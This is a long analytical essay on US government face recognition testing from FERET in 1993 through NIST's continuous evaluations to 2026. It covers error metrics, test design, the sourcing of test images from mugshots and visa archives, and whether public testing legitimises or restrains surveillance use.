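# Government Face Recognition Testing as a Precedent for Measuring Surveillance Capability

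## How face recognition is tested, and four ways a test can affect its use

Face recognition software compares images of faces and scores how likely they are to show the same person. People use it to unlock their phones, border agencies use it to check passports, and police forces use it to identify people in photographs or look for wanted people in crowds. The US government set up a face recognition programme in 1993 and has run public tests of the software since 1994, most of them through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images the developers have never seen and publishes the scores.

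The tests are a good record for studying whether a government restrains or encourages the use of a surveillance technology by measuring it rigorously and in public. Either is plausible, since a police force might reject a system because of its high error rate or buy one because its error rate is low. Much depends on what the tests measure and what they leave out.

### From a face to a score

*Facial Recognition Technology* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) divides face recognition into three steps. The software detects a face in a picture, extracts its features into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares that template with others. Each comparison yields a similarity score, which is higher when the two templates are more alike. Templates are small. The most accurate algorithm in NIST's 2018 test needed 1,024 bytes per face (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Ongoing Face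 Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). Templates are also proprietary, so one company's software cannot read another company's templates.

Verification, or 1:1 matching, checks one face against one claimed identity, as at a passport gate. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches for one face in a database of N people, which may not include the person pictured. Police mostly use face recognition for identification, which is harder because each additional face in the database is another chance of a wrong match.

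The operator of an identification system usually sets a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. In a criminal investigation, the operator may set no threshold and have the software return a fixed number of the closest faces, perhaps 50. A human reviewer then decides whether any of them is the suspect. Such a search always returns faces, even when the suspect is not in the database.

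This choice greatly changes the reported accuracy. Grother and colleagues used a Microsoft algorithm to search police photographs against a database of 12 million people. It failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When they added a threshold strict enough to limit false matches to one search in 1,000, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the algorithm as more than 99% accurate, even though it misses about one person in six at the strict threshold.

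### The two error rates

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. With N people enrolled and a threshold T:

$$\mathrm{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{searches for unlisted people that return a match at or above }T}{\text{all searches for unlisted people}}$$

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them:

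$$\mathrm{FNIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{searches for listed people that fail to return them at or above }T}{\text{all searches for listed people}}$$

If a reviewer looks only at the top few candidates, a correct face further down the list also counts as a miss. The true positive identification rate (TPIR), or hit rate, is one minus the miss rate (FNIR). Grother and colleagues prefer to report misses because, they argue, readers stop noticing differences between rates close to 100%. For example, a fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% doubles the number of misses.

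Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. A system could avoid all false matches by reporting no one, or all misses by reporting everyone, so either error rate is close to worthless without the other. A fair comparison of two algorithms therefore has to hold one rate fixed. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* summarises 1:N results in which NIST held the FPIR at 0.3% and ranked algorithms by how many people they missed.

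Suppose 100,000 people walk past a street camera, 20 of them on a watchlist of 1,000 faces. If the system has an FPIR of 1 in 10,000 and a TPIR of 90%, it will find about 18 of the 20 and raise about 10 false alerts among the other 99,980 people. More than a third of the alerts will be for the wrong person, even at this low error rate, because people who are not on the watchlist far outnumber those who are.

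Now let the police lengthen the watchlist to 10,000 faces, with the same 20 listed people in the crowd. The software has to compare each passer-by with ten times as many faces. If each comparison of two different people has a small, independent chance of producing a false match (the false match rate, or FMR), the standard model that NIST uses gives

$$\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^{N}\approx N\times\mathrm{FMR}$$

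In the example, the FMR is 1 in 10 million. Multiplying it by 1,000 faces gives the original FPIR of 1 in 10,000, and multiplying it by 10,000 faces gives 1 in 1,000. The hit rate hardly changes, so the police now get about 100 false alerts and the same 18 true ones. Roughly 85% of alerts are wrong, although the algorithm hasn't changed.

The rule may not hold for a significant minority of 1:N algorithms, which NIST notes do not work by making N separate comparisons against a threshold. For those, only a trial can show how false alerts grow. For software that two British police forces use, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) estimates one false alert per 60,000 passers-by with 1,000 faces on the list, and one per 6,000 with 10,000. These figures illustrate the rule but do not confirm it, because Mansfield scaled both from a test on a much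 larger list.

The police could get back to about 10 false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system would then miss some wanted people it would otherwise have identified. How many it would miss depends on the product. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, found that raising the threshold from 50 to 60 cut the FPIR about tenfold and lowered the TPIR from 91.7% to 86.7%. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on a drop from 21 false alerts to two. With 20 wanted people in a crowd, the lower TPIR means missing one more of them. A laboratory test cannot settle whether avoiding 90 false alerts is worth missing one more suspect.

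### What a buyer or a citizen can learn from each type of test

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows the error rates, but how well they know them depends on the test. Phillips, Martin, Wilson and colleagues (2000) divided tests into technology, scenario and operational types in *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*, and the field still uses these categories.

A technology test runs every participant's algorithm on the same stored images, so a buyer can compare products fairly and a tester can repeat the test years later to measure progress. The best tests use sequestered data, images that the developers never see. Phillips and colleagues warned that without this precaution, a test measures only how well a developer can tune a system to one set of pictures. Most of NIST's face recognition evaluations are technology tests.

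Test results depend as much on the images as on the algorithm. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield (2010), in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, looked at a NIST fingerprint test and found that one program did better on one government database than on another, while a rival program did the reverse. They concluded that nobody can predict even whether a score will rise or fall when the data change. A buyer whose cameras produce blurred pictures at dusk learns little from a ranking based on well-lit portraits.

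In a scenario test, testers try a complete system, including its cameras, on volunteers in a mock-up of a real setting. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security tested four camera systems and ten matching algorithms by having 575 volunteers walk past the cameras in small groups while bystanders walked around them. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the best combination of camera and algorithm correctly identified 97.4% of people walking in pairs and the worst 64.4%, and the testers traced about 97% of the errors to the cameras and 3% to the algorithms. Anyone choosing a system for that setting from an algorithm ranking alone would therefore have missed the source of most errors.

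However, participants' behaviour can easily distort the results of scenario tests. Wayman and colleagues describe two tests of nearly identical hand-shape readers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The error rate was 0.2% in 1991 and 5% in 1993. An internal inquiry found that one participant had been privately experimenting with ways of placing a hand on the device.

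An operational test measures a particular system in real use, with its actual staff, watchlist and lighting. It comes closest to measuring how often the police will stop the wrong person on a given street, which is what a citizen wants to know. The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a brief for US legislators, calls it the only way to know real-world accuracy, partly because it includes the officer who reviews the matches. According to the brief, this officer may add errors as well as remove them, because people are bad at recognising unfamiliar faces and tend to trust a machine's suggestion, though defenders of police use often say the officer will catch the software's mistakes.

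But misses are nearly invisible in operation. An officer can discover a false alert by stopping someone and checking their identity, but when the system misses a wanted person, that person walks on and nobody records the failure. Wayman and colleagues noted more generally that people who benefit from an error do not report it. To measure misses on a real street, testers have to send people whose identities they know through the crowd and count how many the system finds.

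Operational results are also scarce. Wayman and colleagues knew of only a handful that had been published, which they attributed to operators treating such figures as security-sensitive. In 2023 the Bipartisan Policy Center still found no independent body that ran operational tests across different settings and published the results. Buyers and citizens mostly have to infer operational performance from laboratory scores. Wayman and colleagues thought this inference unsafe because the three types of test measure "incommensurate quantities".

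### Accuracy as power

A system that made no errors would find all 20 wanted people among the 100,000 and flag nobody else. The rates would all be the same whether the 20 were violent offenders or the organisers of a strike.

A power-relevant capability is a technology's ability to help whoever holds it watch, control or exclude others on a large scale. Finding a few listed people in a large crowd is one such capability. Face recognition tests measure it inversely, as the miss rate, which is how often a system fails to find someone who is on the list. Testers treat a miss as a defect, but a miss also lets a dissident on the list stay anonymous.

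In NIST's 2018 test, Grother and colleagues enlarged the database from 640,000 people to 12 million, and the share of searches in which the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first rose only from 0.27% to 0.45%. They called this growth "benign" and considered it the basic reason face recognition is useful for large-scale searches. That is a fair engineering judgement, but the same result is also evidence that a state could search for one face among most of the adults of a medium-sized country and expect to find it, at least with good photographs and someone to review the results.

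Errors matter because a false match can put an innocent person in jail. But when errors are the reason for limiting face recognition, more accurate software removes that reason while making the system more useful to anyone who wants to track people.

### Four effects, and the evidence for each

A test can affect how a technology is used in at least four ways, and most claims for or against public testing fall under one of them. The names used for them below are not standard terms in biometrics.

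Buyers may use the scores to choose a product, which is a *selection effect*. NIST disclaims any endorsement of the products it tests, but the 2018 report advises users to prefer the most accurate algorithm, other things being equal, and says that some developers' products should not be deployed. Companies act as if buyers pay attention to the scores. For example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) issued a press release about its top results in NIST's latest 1:N benchmark. This is evidence only of marketing. Better evidence that scores affect purchases would be a tender that requires a certain score, or a buyer who dropped a supplier after a poor one.

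A test has a *target effect* when developers work towards whatever it rewards. This is partly intended. Phillips and colleagues counted identifying the most promising approaches among the purposes of a technology test, and the Policing Project credits NIST's comparisons with spurring improvement through competition. If there is a target effect, performance should improve faster on the kinds of image in the test than on other kinds. In 2018 some developers cut their misses as much as fivefold between February and June, after NIST had given them technical feedback on a first round. The timing is consistent with a target effect, but the evidence is weak because the period was only four months and fell during a boom in machine learning.

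A *legitimation effect* occurs when somebody cites a test as a reason to deploy. It is the easiest of the four effects to document because legitimation has to happen in public. London's Metropolitan Police said in 2023 that a laboratory study had given it the confidence to resume live face recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Britain's Home Office wrote that the findings from a later set of tests would inform the settings, operator training and rollout of a national service for police, as if the decision to roll it out had already been made.

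The *warning effect*, which advocates of restraint would hope for, occurs when a test reveals a danger in time for someone to act on it. Evidence for it would be a halt, a narrower use or a refused purchase that came after the finding, cited it, and lasted. Lesser responses are more common and harder to judge. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* records that the British government asked the police inspectorate to investigate after a test found bias in one algorithm. It also reports that the police are confident existing training and procedures already protect the public. An inspection may lead to restraint, but it does not itself limit use. This warning also concerned errors, whereas a warning about surveillance power would have to treat a good score as the danger.

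### Cause or record

Even when progress or deployment clearly came after a test, the order doesn't show whether the test caused it or only recorded it.

Technical progress is the clearest case. Between 2013 and 2018, the best algorithm's misses on the same NIST test fell by a factor of 20. Grother and colleagues say that open public evaluations have "fostered improvements in the state of the art". They also attribute the gains of those five years to deep convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning that developers adopted in full to replace older methods. Much of the early research on these networks focused on news and social media photographs and used other benchmarks. NIST did not invent the method, but its rankings may have sped up the switch by showing weaker developers how far behind they were. The Congressional Research Service also gives the government only part of the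 credit. Estimating the tests' effect more precisely would require comparing developers who took part with similar ones who did not, and the latter have no NIST scores.

Deployment poses a different problem, because the body that wants to use a system often orders the test. The Metropolitan Police had obtained Home Office funding for the study that gave it confidence. Perhaps it would have resumed live face recognition anyway and justified it some other way. It may equally have been unable to answer its critics without a favourable number, in which case the study mattered a great deal, even if reading it changed no officer's mind.

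The surviving evidence is also lopsided. Companies announce good rankings and police forces announce resumed operations, but an official who drops a planned purchase after seeing the error rates doesn't issue a press release. Counting public statements will therefore make legitimation and selection look more common than they are, and warning less common. The most useful evidence is a dated decision that gives a test result as its reason, together with any evidence of what the same officials were planning before they saw the result.

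## The FERET program and the first vendor tests, 1993 to 2006

Officials left a written record of what they planned for the first US programme before they saw any test results. In September 1993 the Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office launched the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET) to develop software that could help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. The office sponsored it until 1998, at a total cost of more than $6.5 million, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*. The critical history *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure* argues that the War on Drugs had replaced the Cold War as the justification for such research, which would explain the unusual sponsor.

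The Army Research Laboratory managed the technical work under P. Jonathon Phillips, an engineer who later directed NIST's tests. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) listed the intended uses. Police would search books of mugshots with a surveillance photo or an artist's sketch. Cameras would monitor airports, border crossings and hallways for particular people. Other uses included "finding and logging multiple appearances of individuals over time in surveillance videos" and catching people who held several driving licences or made several welfare claims.

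The programme concentrated on two of these. In the first, an officer would look through the 20 mugshots most like a suspect's photo and make the final decision. In the second, a system would pick out a few suspected terrorists or smugglers from a large crowd of strangers. British police now call these retrospective and live face recognition.

### How FERET compared the laboratories

In 1993 the sponsors could not tell which laboratory was ahead. Papers usually reported more than 95% correct recognition, but on fewer than 50 people, and each team used its own photographs and scoring. FERET replaced these separate tests with a shared set of development images, a withheld set of test images, a common procedure and published scores.

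The FERET program began with photography sessions directed by Harry Wechsler of George Mason University. The 15 sessions, held between August 1993 and July 1996, produced 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Volunteers signed a release form and posed in front of a plain paper backdrop, facing the camera with two different expressions and then turning their heads. Some came back more than two years later, so researchers could study for the first time how well software recognized faces after a year or more of change. Some people questioned the mix of ages, races and sexes among the volunteers. Phillips and colleagues replied that the key issue at that stage was performance on a large number of people.

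Before the March 1995 test, the organisers gave developers about 300 sets of images and withheld the rest so that nobody could tune software to them.

For the first test, in August 1994, a government official visited each laboratory with two data tapes. One held the gallery, the images of known people, and the other held the probes, the images to identify. The organisers had replaced the file names with random numbers so that no program could match faces by file name. They had also darkened or shrunk some pictures, and in others had swapped light and dark on the clothing to catch any program that relied on clothing to identify people. Each laboratory had three days to run its software on a few ordinary workstations. For each probe in the main test, the software returned the 50 most similar faces in order. The official then took the results away for scoring, and the laboratory kept none of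 the images.

The main score was the share of probes for which the right person appeared among the top k faces. If P is a set of probes and R<sub>k</sub> is the number whose correct match ranks k or better, then

$$\text{score}(k)=\frac{R_k}{|P|}$$

The University of Southern California's algorithm ranked the right person in the top ten for 43 of 50 photographs (86%) taken on a different day from the gallery picture. A separate test simulated screening for terrorists at an airport. Its gallery contained only 25 people, and most of the 305 probes showed people who were not in it. The organisers plotted correct identifications against false alarms.

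Comparable scores gave the sponsors several ways to steer the field, most directly through funding. Defense and law enforcement officials had chosen five laboratories from 24 proposals, and after the first year they extended the contracts of USC, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a company called TASC. Scores can't have been the only basis, since TASC had a reported result on only one of the three tests in 1994. Laboratories with FERET money had to take the tests, and others, such as Rockefeller University and the University of Maryland, took them without payment.

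The organisers also steered the work by choosing what to test. In March 1995 they enlarged the gallery from 317 people to 831 and put more weight on photographs taken on different days. In September 1996 they reported separate scores for photographs taken more than a year apart. Police may search against mugshots that are years old, so these changes brought the test closer to the sponsors' intended use.

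Finally, the scores influenced what the sponsors chose to build. Phillips and colleagues wrote that the sponsors decided to go ahead with real-time demonstration systems partly because of the March 1995 results. This is an early example of a dated decision to move closer to deployment, with a test result cited as a reason.

### The vendor test of 2000

By 2000 companies were selling dozens of face recognition systems, and government agencies kept asking the people behind FERET which ones worked. The counterdrug office, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Institute of Justice responded by sponsoring the first Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which Navy staff ran in May and June that year. Vendors had to compare 13,872 images with one another, which took more than 192 million comparisons.

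One aim was to counter exaggerated sales claims. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001), in *Evaluation Report*, complained that vendors and customers were quoting outstanding figures that were "virtually useless" without details of the test. Their own results were much less flattering. When the two photographs of a person were taken at least a year apart, the best system ranked the right person first in 35% to 65% of searches, depending on the set of images.

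The second part of the test used complete systems and live volunteers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2000* (Blackburn, Phillips and Bone, 2001) describes an imagined office building whose security staff want to use the pictures from employees' old identity badges, without asking anyone to enrol. The employees "may not be aware that they are being checked", and the guards also want to spot known criminals loitering in the lobby. The testers treated the employees' ignorance as a technical difficulty, because people who don't know about a camera don't look into it. All the systems did considerably worse with the old pictures than with new ones taken in the test room. Three of the five systems also tried to identify a person from a glossy photograph held up to the camera.

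These results could embarrass only the companies that took part. Eight vendors signed up, but four withdrew and only one of those returned. Of the three that stayed out, one told the organisers that the test was too unconstrained for its current product, and another objected to the method. The test therefore gave buyers no independent score for either company's product.

The sponsors' application form told vendors that agencies would use the results as "a major factor" in future procurement or development, but the report warned readers that it was not a buyer's guide, because no single system was best for every purpose. Vendors could quote their results in advertising if they added that the government did not endorse the product and linked to the full report.

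### Visa photographs after 11 September

In response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave NIST a role in setting biometric standards for visas and borders through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Enhanced Border Security Act of 2002. The PATRIOT Act also required NIST to measure how accurate the technologies were. NIST ran its 2002 vendor test in response to these laws. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002* describes the purpose of these evaluations as helping government and police agencies determine "where and how" they could best deploy face recognition, a purpose that did not include determining whether they should deploy it.

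The sponsors now included the State Department, the FBI and the new Transportation Security Administration, as well as NIST, DARPA and the National Institute of Justice. The State Department also supplied the main set of photographs, 121,589 images of 37,437 people from its archive of Mexican visa applicants. Unlike FERET's volunteers, who had signed release forms to take part in face recognition research, these people had submitted their photographs to apply for visas. The testers encoded the applicants' names and published lookalike images in place of the real ones.

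Ten companies took part in the 2002 vendor test. Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002* that the best systems correctly verified 90% of people from indoor photographs when the testers set them to accept 1% of impostors. With outdoor photographs, the figure fell to about 50%. Error rates on comparable indoor images had halved since 2000.

The visa archive was large enough to show how searches got worse as databases grew. The best system ranked the right person first in 85% of searches of 800 people, 83% for 1,600 and 73% for 37,437. Each doubling of the database lowered that rate by two or three percentage points. If that had continued, the system would have succeeded only about half the time with 12 million people. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that the best miss rate in recent NIST tests with 12.4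 million people was only 0.13%.

The results were worse still for watchlists, such as those meant to catch terrorists at airports. With 300 people on the list and a false alarm rate of 1%, the best system detected and correctly identified 69% of the listed people. At that setting, an airport that scanned 100,000 travellers would get about 1,000 false alarms and miss roughly three in ten listed people, even with pictures as good as visa photographs.

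Phillips and colleagues also published the first results by sex and age. The top systems' identification rates were six to nine percentage points higher for men than for women. Their rates averaged 62% for people aged 18 to 22 and 74% for those aged 38 to 42. The testers advised users to allow for these differences.

The evaluators repeated that the test was not a buyer's guide, but the trade press read it as one. Route Fifty's *NIST rates facial recognition systems* (2003) opened by reporting that NIST had identified three companies' software as the most reliable.

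### The Grand Challenge and the error rates from 1993 to 2006

In the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, which ran from May 2004 to March 2006, the government set developers the goal of cutting errors to a tenth of their 2002 level. In verification, the best systems of 2002 turned away about 20% of genuine users (the false reject rate) when they accepted 1 in 1,000 impostors (the false accept rate). The goal was a false reject rate of 2% at the same false accept rate.

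The organisers of the Grand Challenge gave companies and universities 50,000 recordings, including high-resolution photographs and three-dimensional scans, and a set of experiments to run on them. Participants knew who was in the pictures and reported their own scores. The Grand Challenge was therefore a development project, and the 2006 vendor test was its evaluation, using images of people whom no participant had seen before. The Department of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI, the National Institute of Justice and the Technical Support Working Group sponsored that test. Thirteen groups completed the large-scale face tests.

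The best of them beat the goal. *FRVT 2006 and ICE 2006 Large-Scale Results* (Phillips, Scruggs and colleagues, 2007) presents the result as the last in a series that began with FERET. All the figures are for a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Year | Algorithm | Images | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Eigenfaces, an early method that testers later reconstructed and supplied with eye positions | FERET photographs from different days | 79% |
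| 1997 | USC, fully automatic | The same FERET photographs | Just over 50% |
| 2002 | Cognitec, Eyematic and Identix | Low-resolution visa photographs | 20% |
| 2006 | Neven Vision | Very high-resolution studio photographs | 1% |

Phillips and colleagues describe this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude in 13 years, which rounds up a factor of 79. That figure overstates how much the software improved, because the pictures improved too. When the testers ran the 2006 algorithms on the old visa photographs, most of the leading ones still rejected about 5% of genuine users. From this comparison, they attributed a four- to sixfold gain since 2002 to better algorithms and the rest to sharper images and steadier lighting. The 1% figure comes from studio portraits of 336 people at the University of Notre Dame and describes only the leading algorithms. Phillips said in an interview for Live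 Science's *Feds* that some of the 13 groups had done no better than the systems of 2002.

The series also provides little information about searching crowds. A false accept rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for a passport gate, where the system makes one comparison per traveller. With a watchlist of 1,000 faces, the same rate would produce a false match for about 63% of passers-by who are not on the list, assuming the comparisons are independent. A street system would therefore need a far stricter threshold, which would make it miss more of the people who are on the list.

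The 2006 test was also the first in the series to compare software with humans. Twenty-six students looked at 80 pairs of unfamiliar faces for two seconds each and judged whether each pair showed the same person. The lighting differed within each pair, and the testers had chosen pairs that about half the algorithms got right. When the students and the algorithms wrongly accepted 5% of the pairs that showed different people, six of the seven algorithms did at least as well as the students. The experiment was small, but it weakened the assumption that humans always judge matches better than software.

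### Was it a neutral yardstick?

A sympathetic reading of this history is that government scientists tested face recognition honestly and others later used the technology for surveillance. The claim about honest testing is largely right. The testers withheld their images, supervised the tests and published results that flattered nobody. Blackburn and colleagues thought that an evaluator should have nothing to gain if one algorithm beat another. The sponsors met that standard because they had no stake in which laboratory won.

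FERET's sponsors wanted at least one entrant to succeed. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, a survey of more than 100 face datasets, conclude that the US government promoted the technology from the start for criminal investigation and surveillance. The programme's own documents support this conclusion. A 1996 list of intended uses included mugshot searches, airport watchlists and logging people's movements, so agencies that later used face recognition in these ways were using it for the purposes the sponsors had set.

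An agency that wants a working system has good reason to want honest measurements, since inflated figures would lead it to waste money. But it has less reason to ask whether a system might work too well, and the testers measured only errors.

The size of the target effect is harder to establish. Phillips and colleagues call the government's evaluations and challenge problems "one key factor" in the fall in errors, but they were assessing their own programme and had no comparison group. Still, FERET supplied things the field had lacked. More than 100 outside groups received its development images, and NIST says that many of the algorithms FERET tested became the basis of commercial products.

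The poor results are the best evidence on the other side. They gave buyers independent figures to compare with vendors' claims, at least for companies that took part. Their most visible effect, however, was on research, where developers set out to fix a weakness the testers had published. In 2002 the testers called outdoor recognition a "research challenge area". The Grand Challenge then included an experiment that matched studio portraits with pictures taken in hallways, atria and outdoors. By 2006 the best algorithms performed better on such pictures than the best systems of 2002 had on indoor ones.

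It is unclear whether the poor results also slowed any deployment. An airport manager who read the watchlist figures in 2003 had good reason to wait, but only the airports' and agencies' purchasing records could show whether anyone did. The clearest official response was in a report to Congress that included the main findings of the 2002 test. In it, NIST and the Justice and State Departments recommended that the border system use fingerprints as well as faces. This was sensible because face recognition was unreliable, and it meant collecting two biometrics from each traveller.

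## NIST's continuous public test, 2010 to 2026

After the 2006 vendor test, NIST tested searches of police mugshots in 2010 and 2013. A company that did badly in one round had to wait years for another chance. NIST has since made its testing permanent. It opened a continuous verification test in February 2017, restarted its identification test in February 2018, and made that one continuous in autumn 2019.

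### How a developer takes part

Any company, university or research institute in the world can enter for free. Entrants must first sign an agreement. The January 2021 version, *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, forbids anonymous entries and states that NIST will publish all results under the organisation's name. The developer then compiles its algorithm into a software library, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read, encrypts it and sends it to NIST. This is a black-box test, meaning that NIST learns how well the algorithm performs but not how it works, so companies can enter without revealing trade secrets.

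NIST runs the software on its own computers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes the largest trial. The software first makes a template from one mugshot of each of 12 million people. It then searches that gallery with 154,549 later photographs of people who are in it, which gives the miss rate, and with about 331,000 photographs of people who are not, which gives the rate of false matches. The software is not allowed to learn from these images during the test.

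NIST posts the scores on its website within a few weeks, in a table that anyone can sort. A developer can submit a new version every four months, an interval NIST chose to keep testing in step with development. The developer can use each new score to check whether its latest changes helped on pictures it has never seen. Three scores a year are far too few to tune an algorithm to particular photographs, but may be enough to steer it towards the kinds of photograph NIST uses.

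These rules close one of the gaps in the test of 2000, when half the vendors who signed up withdrew. A developer can no longer withdraw once NIST has received its software. It can still choose not to enter, and nobody records that it did. NIST thought its 2018 entrants made up most of the industry, but noted that other companies claiming to do face recognition and most universities working in the field had not taken part. The entries are also prototypes that need not be on sale, so a police force cannot assume that the product it is offered contains the algorithm NIST ranked.

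In 2023 NIST split the programme in two. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a web page that it has since updated, explains that tests of identity matching became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Tests of software that analyses a picture without identifying anyone became the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). FATE includes tests of age estimation and of the detection of "morphs", pictures that blend two people's faces. The entry procedure stayed the same.

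In October 2026, NIST began requiring newcomers to the identification test to meet minimum standards in the verification test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). It already expected developers to show high accuracy in verification first (NIST, 2019). The minimum saves the considerable computing time needed to search 12 million faces with software that has no chance of doing well. In 2021 the miss rates in a single scenario ranged from a few tenths of 1% to more than 50%, and that spread was one of the most useful things a police force could learn from the test. If weak newcomers never reach the identification table, however, they will be missing from the place police buyers are most likely to look.

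### Whose faces NIST uses

The main set consists of 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, which US police and other law enforcement agencies took between 2002 and 2017. Charles Romine, who directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, testified to a congressional committee in February 2020 that the FBI had provided the mugshots (Romine, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*). A separate set holds 3.2 million small, low-contrast pictures from cheap webcams on flexible arms, which staff also used when detaining people. NIST also set aside 200,000 side views. Police have taken side views for more than a century for people to look at, and until recently software could not use them.

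The other sets come from immigration. NIST enrols 1.6 million reference portraits, which officials took in immigration offices, with proper lighting and a white background, when people applied for benefits such as visas. It searches these with two poorer kinds of picture. Border officers took the first kind at airport immigration lanes, often against bright lights and with other travellers in the background. The second kind comes from kiosks where registered travellers check themselves in, and these pictures were not intended for face recognition. The kiosk camera sits above a touchscreen and often catches people looking down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and it cuts off the foreheads or eyes of tall travellers. For a separate study of airport boarding, NIST ran simulations on photographs of actual travellers entering and leaving the United States.

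Unlike FERET's volunteers, who had signed a release form, the people in these sets had not volunteered. Someone under arrest has little choice about a mugshot, and a traveller who objects to the camera at the border may have to give up the journey. Since police take mugshots on arrest, the gallery presumably includes people who were never convicted. NIST also used 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateur photographers, which it took from the internet.

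The objection is that the government used all these people to test a technology they might well oppose. They are also likely to bear more of its consequences than most, because police and border agencies search for people with arrest records or immigration files more than for anyone else.

NIST's Research Protections Office reviewed the project and decided that it was not human subjects research under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects people who take part in studies. The rule therefore did not require informed consent from the people in the photographs. That decision settles the legal question, but it is not a reason for those people to be content. The report's illustrations show how far the practice has moved from FERET's. Grother and colleagues took their sample mugshots from a collection that anyone can download, of people whom police had photographed more than once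 and who had since died.

NIST's practice has a serious defence. NIST does not publish the main sets of pictures, give them to developers or use them to look for any particular person. The agencies that supplied the pictures were already searching them. Most importantly, this kind of test needs pictures of a very large number of people. NIST's searches involve almost 4 trillion comparisons between faces to measure a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 on a gallery of 12 million. The FERET collection, with 1,199 people, was too small for this, and a test that recruited only volunteers would have left buyers dependent on vendors' claims about large databases.

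That argument shows why the pictures are useful, but not why the government could not at least have told people about this use or let them opt out. A gallery of 12 million could have lost many pictures without much harm to the statistics.

### What the scores record

NIST reports two kinds of miss rate, which have changed very differently. The first, for investigations, is the share of searches in which the right person is not the top result. The second, for automatic alerts, is the share of listed people missed when a threshold limits false matches to 1 search in 1,000.

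The first rate, for 2010, is inferred. Grother and colleagues reported in 2018 that NEC, the Japanese company with the best algorithm of 2013, had cut its misses by about 30% between 2010 and 2013, while other active developers had cut theirs by about 10%. NEC's rate in 2013 was 4.1%, so it must have been just under 6% in 2010. The table gives the best results after that. The figures for 12 million people leave out mislabelled pictures and images that aren't frontal faces, such as tattoos and portraits printed on T-shirts.

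| Algorithms submitted | People in the gallery | Right person not ranked first | Missed, with false matches in 1 search in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| June 2018 | 12 million | 0.27% | 10.5% |
| Late 2018 | 12 million | 0.13% | not listed |
| By early 2021 | 12 million | about 0.1% | 3% to 5% |

The twentyfold improvement that NIST announced in 2018 comes from the first two rows. NIST repeated its earlier test exactly, with the same pictures, so better photographs cannot explain any of the gain, as they did for part of the gain up to 2006. Algorithms from at least 28 developers outperformed the best one from 2013. But the factor of 20 applies only to investigations. With the strict threshold, misses fell about sixfold, from 9.7% to 1.6%. This smaller gain is the relevant one for a city that wants cameras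 to raise alerts without a person checking every face.

The gap between the two rates was wider on the larger gallery, where the correct face often ranked first but scored too low to count as a match. By early 2021 the two best algorithms had reduced these misses to between 3% and 5%. All the others still missed more than 8%.

Lookalikes explain much of the remaining errors. As testers raised the match threshold, the two leading algorithms lost little accuracy until false matches fell to about 1 search in 400. Beyond that point, misses rose steeply because genuine matches between old or poor photographs scored no higher than false matches between lookalikes. In the extreme case of twins, the software often scored one twin's photograph as a match for the other, and NIST estimated that hundreds of thousands of the people in its mugshot set have a twin. According to Grother and colleagues, searches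 using all ten fingerprints do not have this limit.

To measure the effect of ageing, NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with more than 10 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. Eighteen years of ageing reduced every algorithm's accuracy more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million did. The best algorithms still made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. NIST suggests photographing people again on a schedule, as governments already do when they renew passports, and a police force could do the same to keep its database accurate. The results also mean that a person photographed once may stay recognisable for a large part of their adult life.

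Based on such results, NIST advised users in 2019 to check whether their installed software predated the latest prototypes and to ask their suppliers for newer versions. It added that searches that had once failed might now succeed, so police could revisit unsolved cases. An archive of faces therefore becomes more powerful as software improves, even if nobody adds a picture to it. A blurred image that was useless when police stored it in 2008 could identify someone ten years later. NIST also listed reasons not to call face recognition a solved problem, including weak algorithms, bad photographs, ageing and twins. All the reasons it listed concerned searches that go wrong.

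### Where the test has stopped measuring progress

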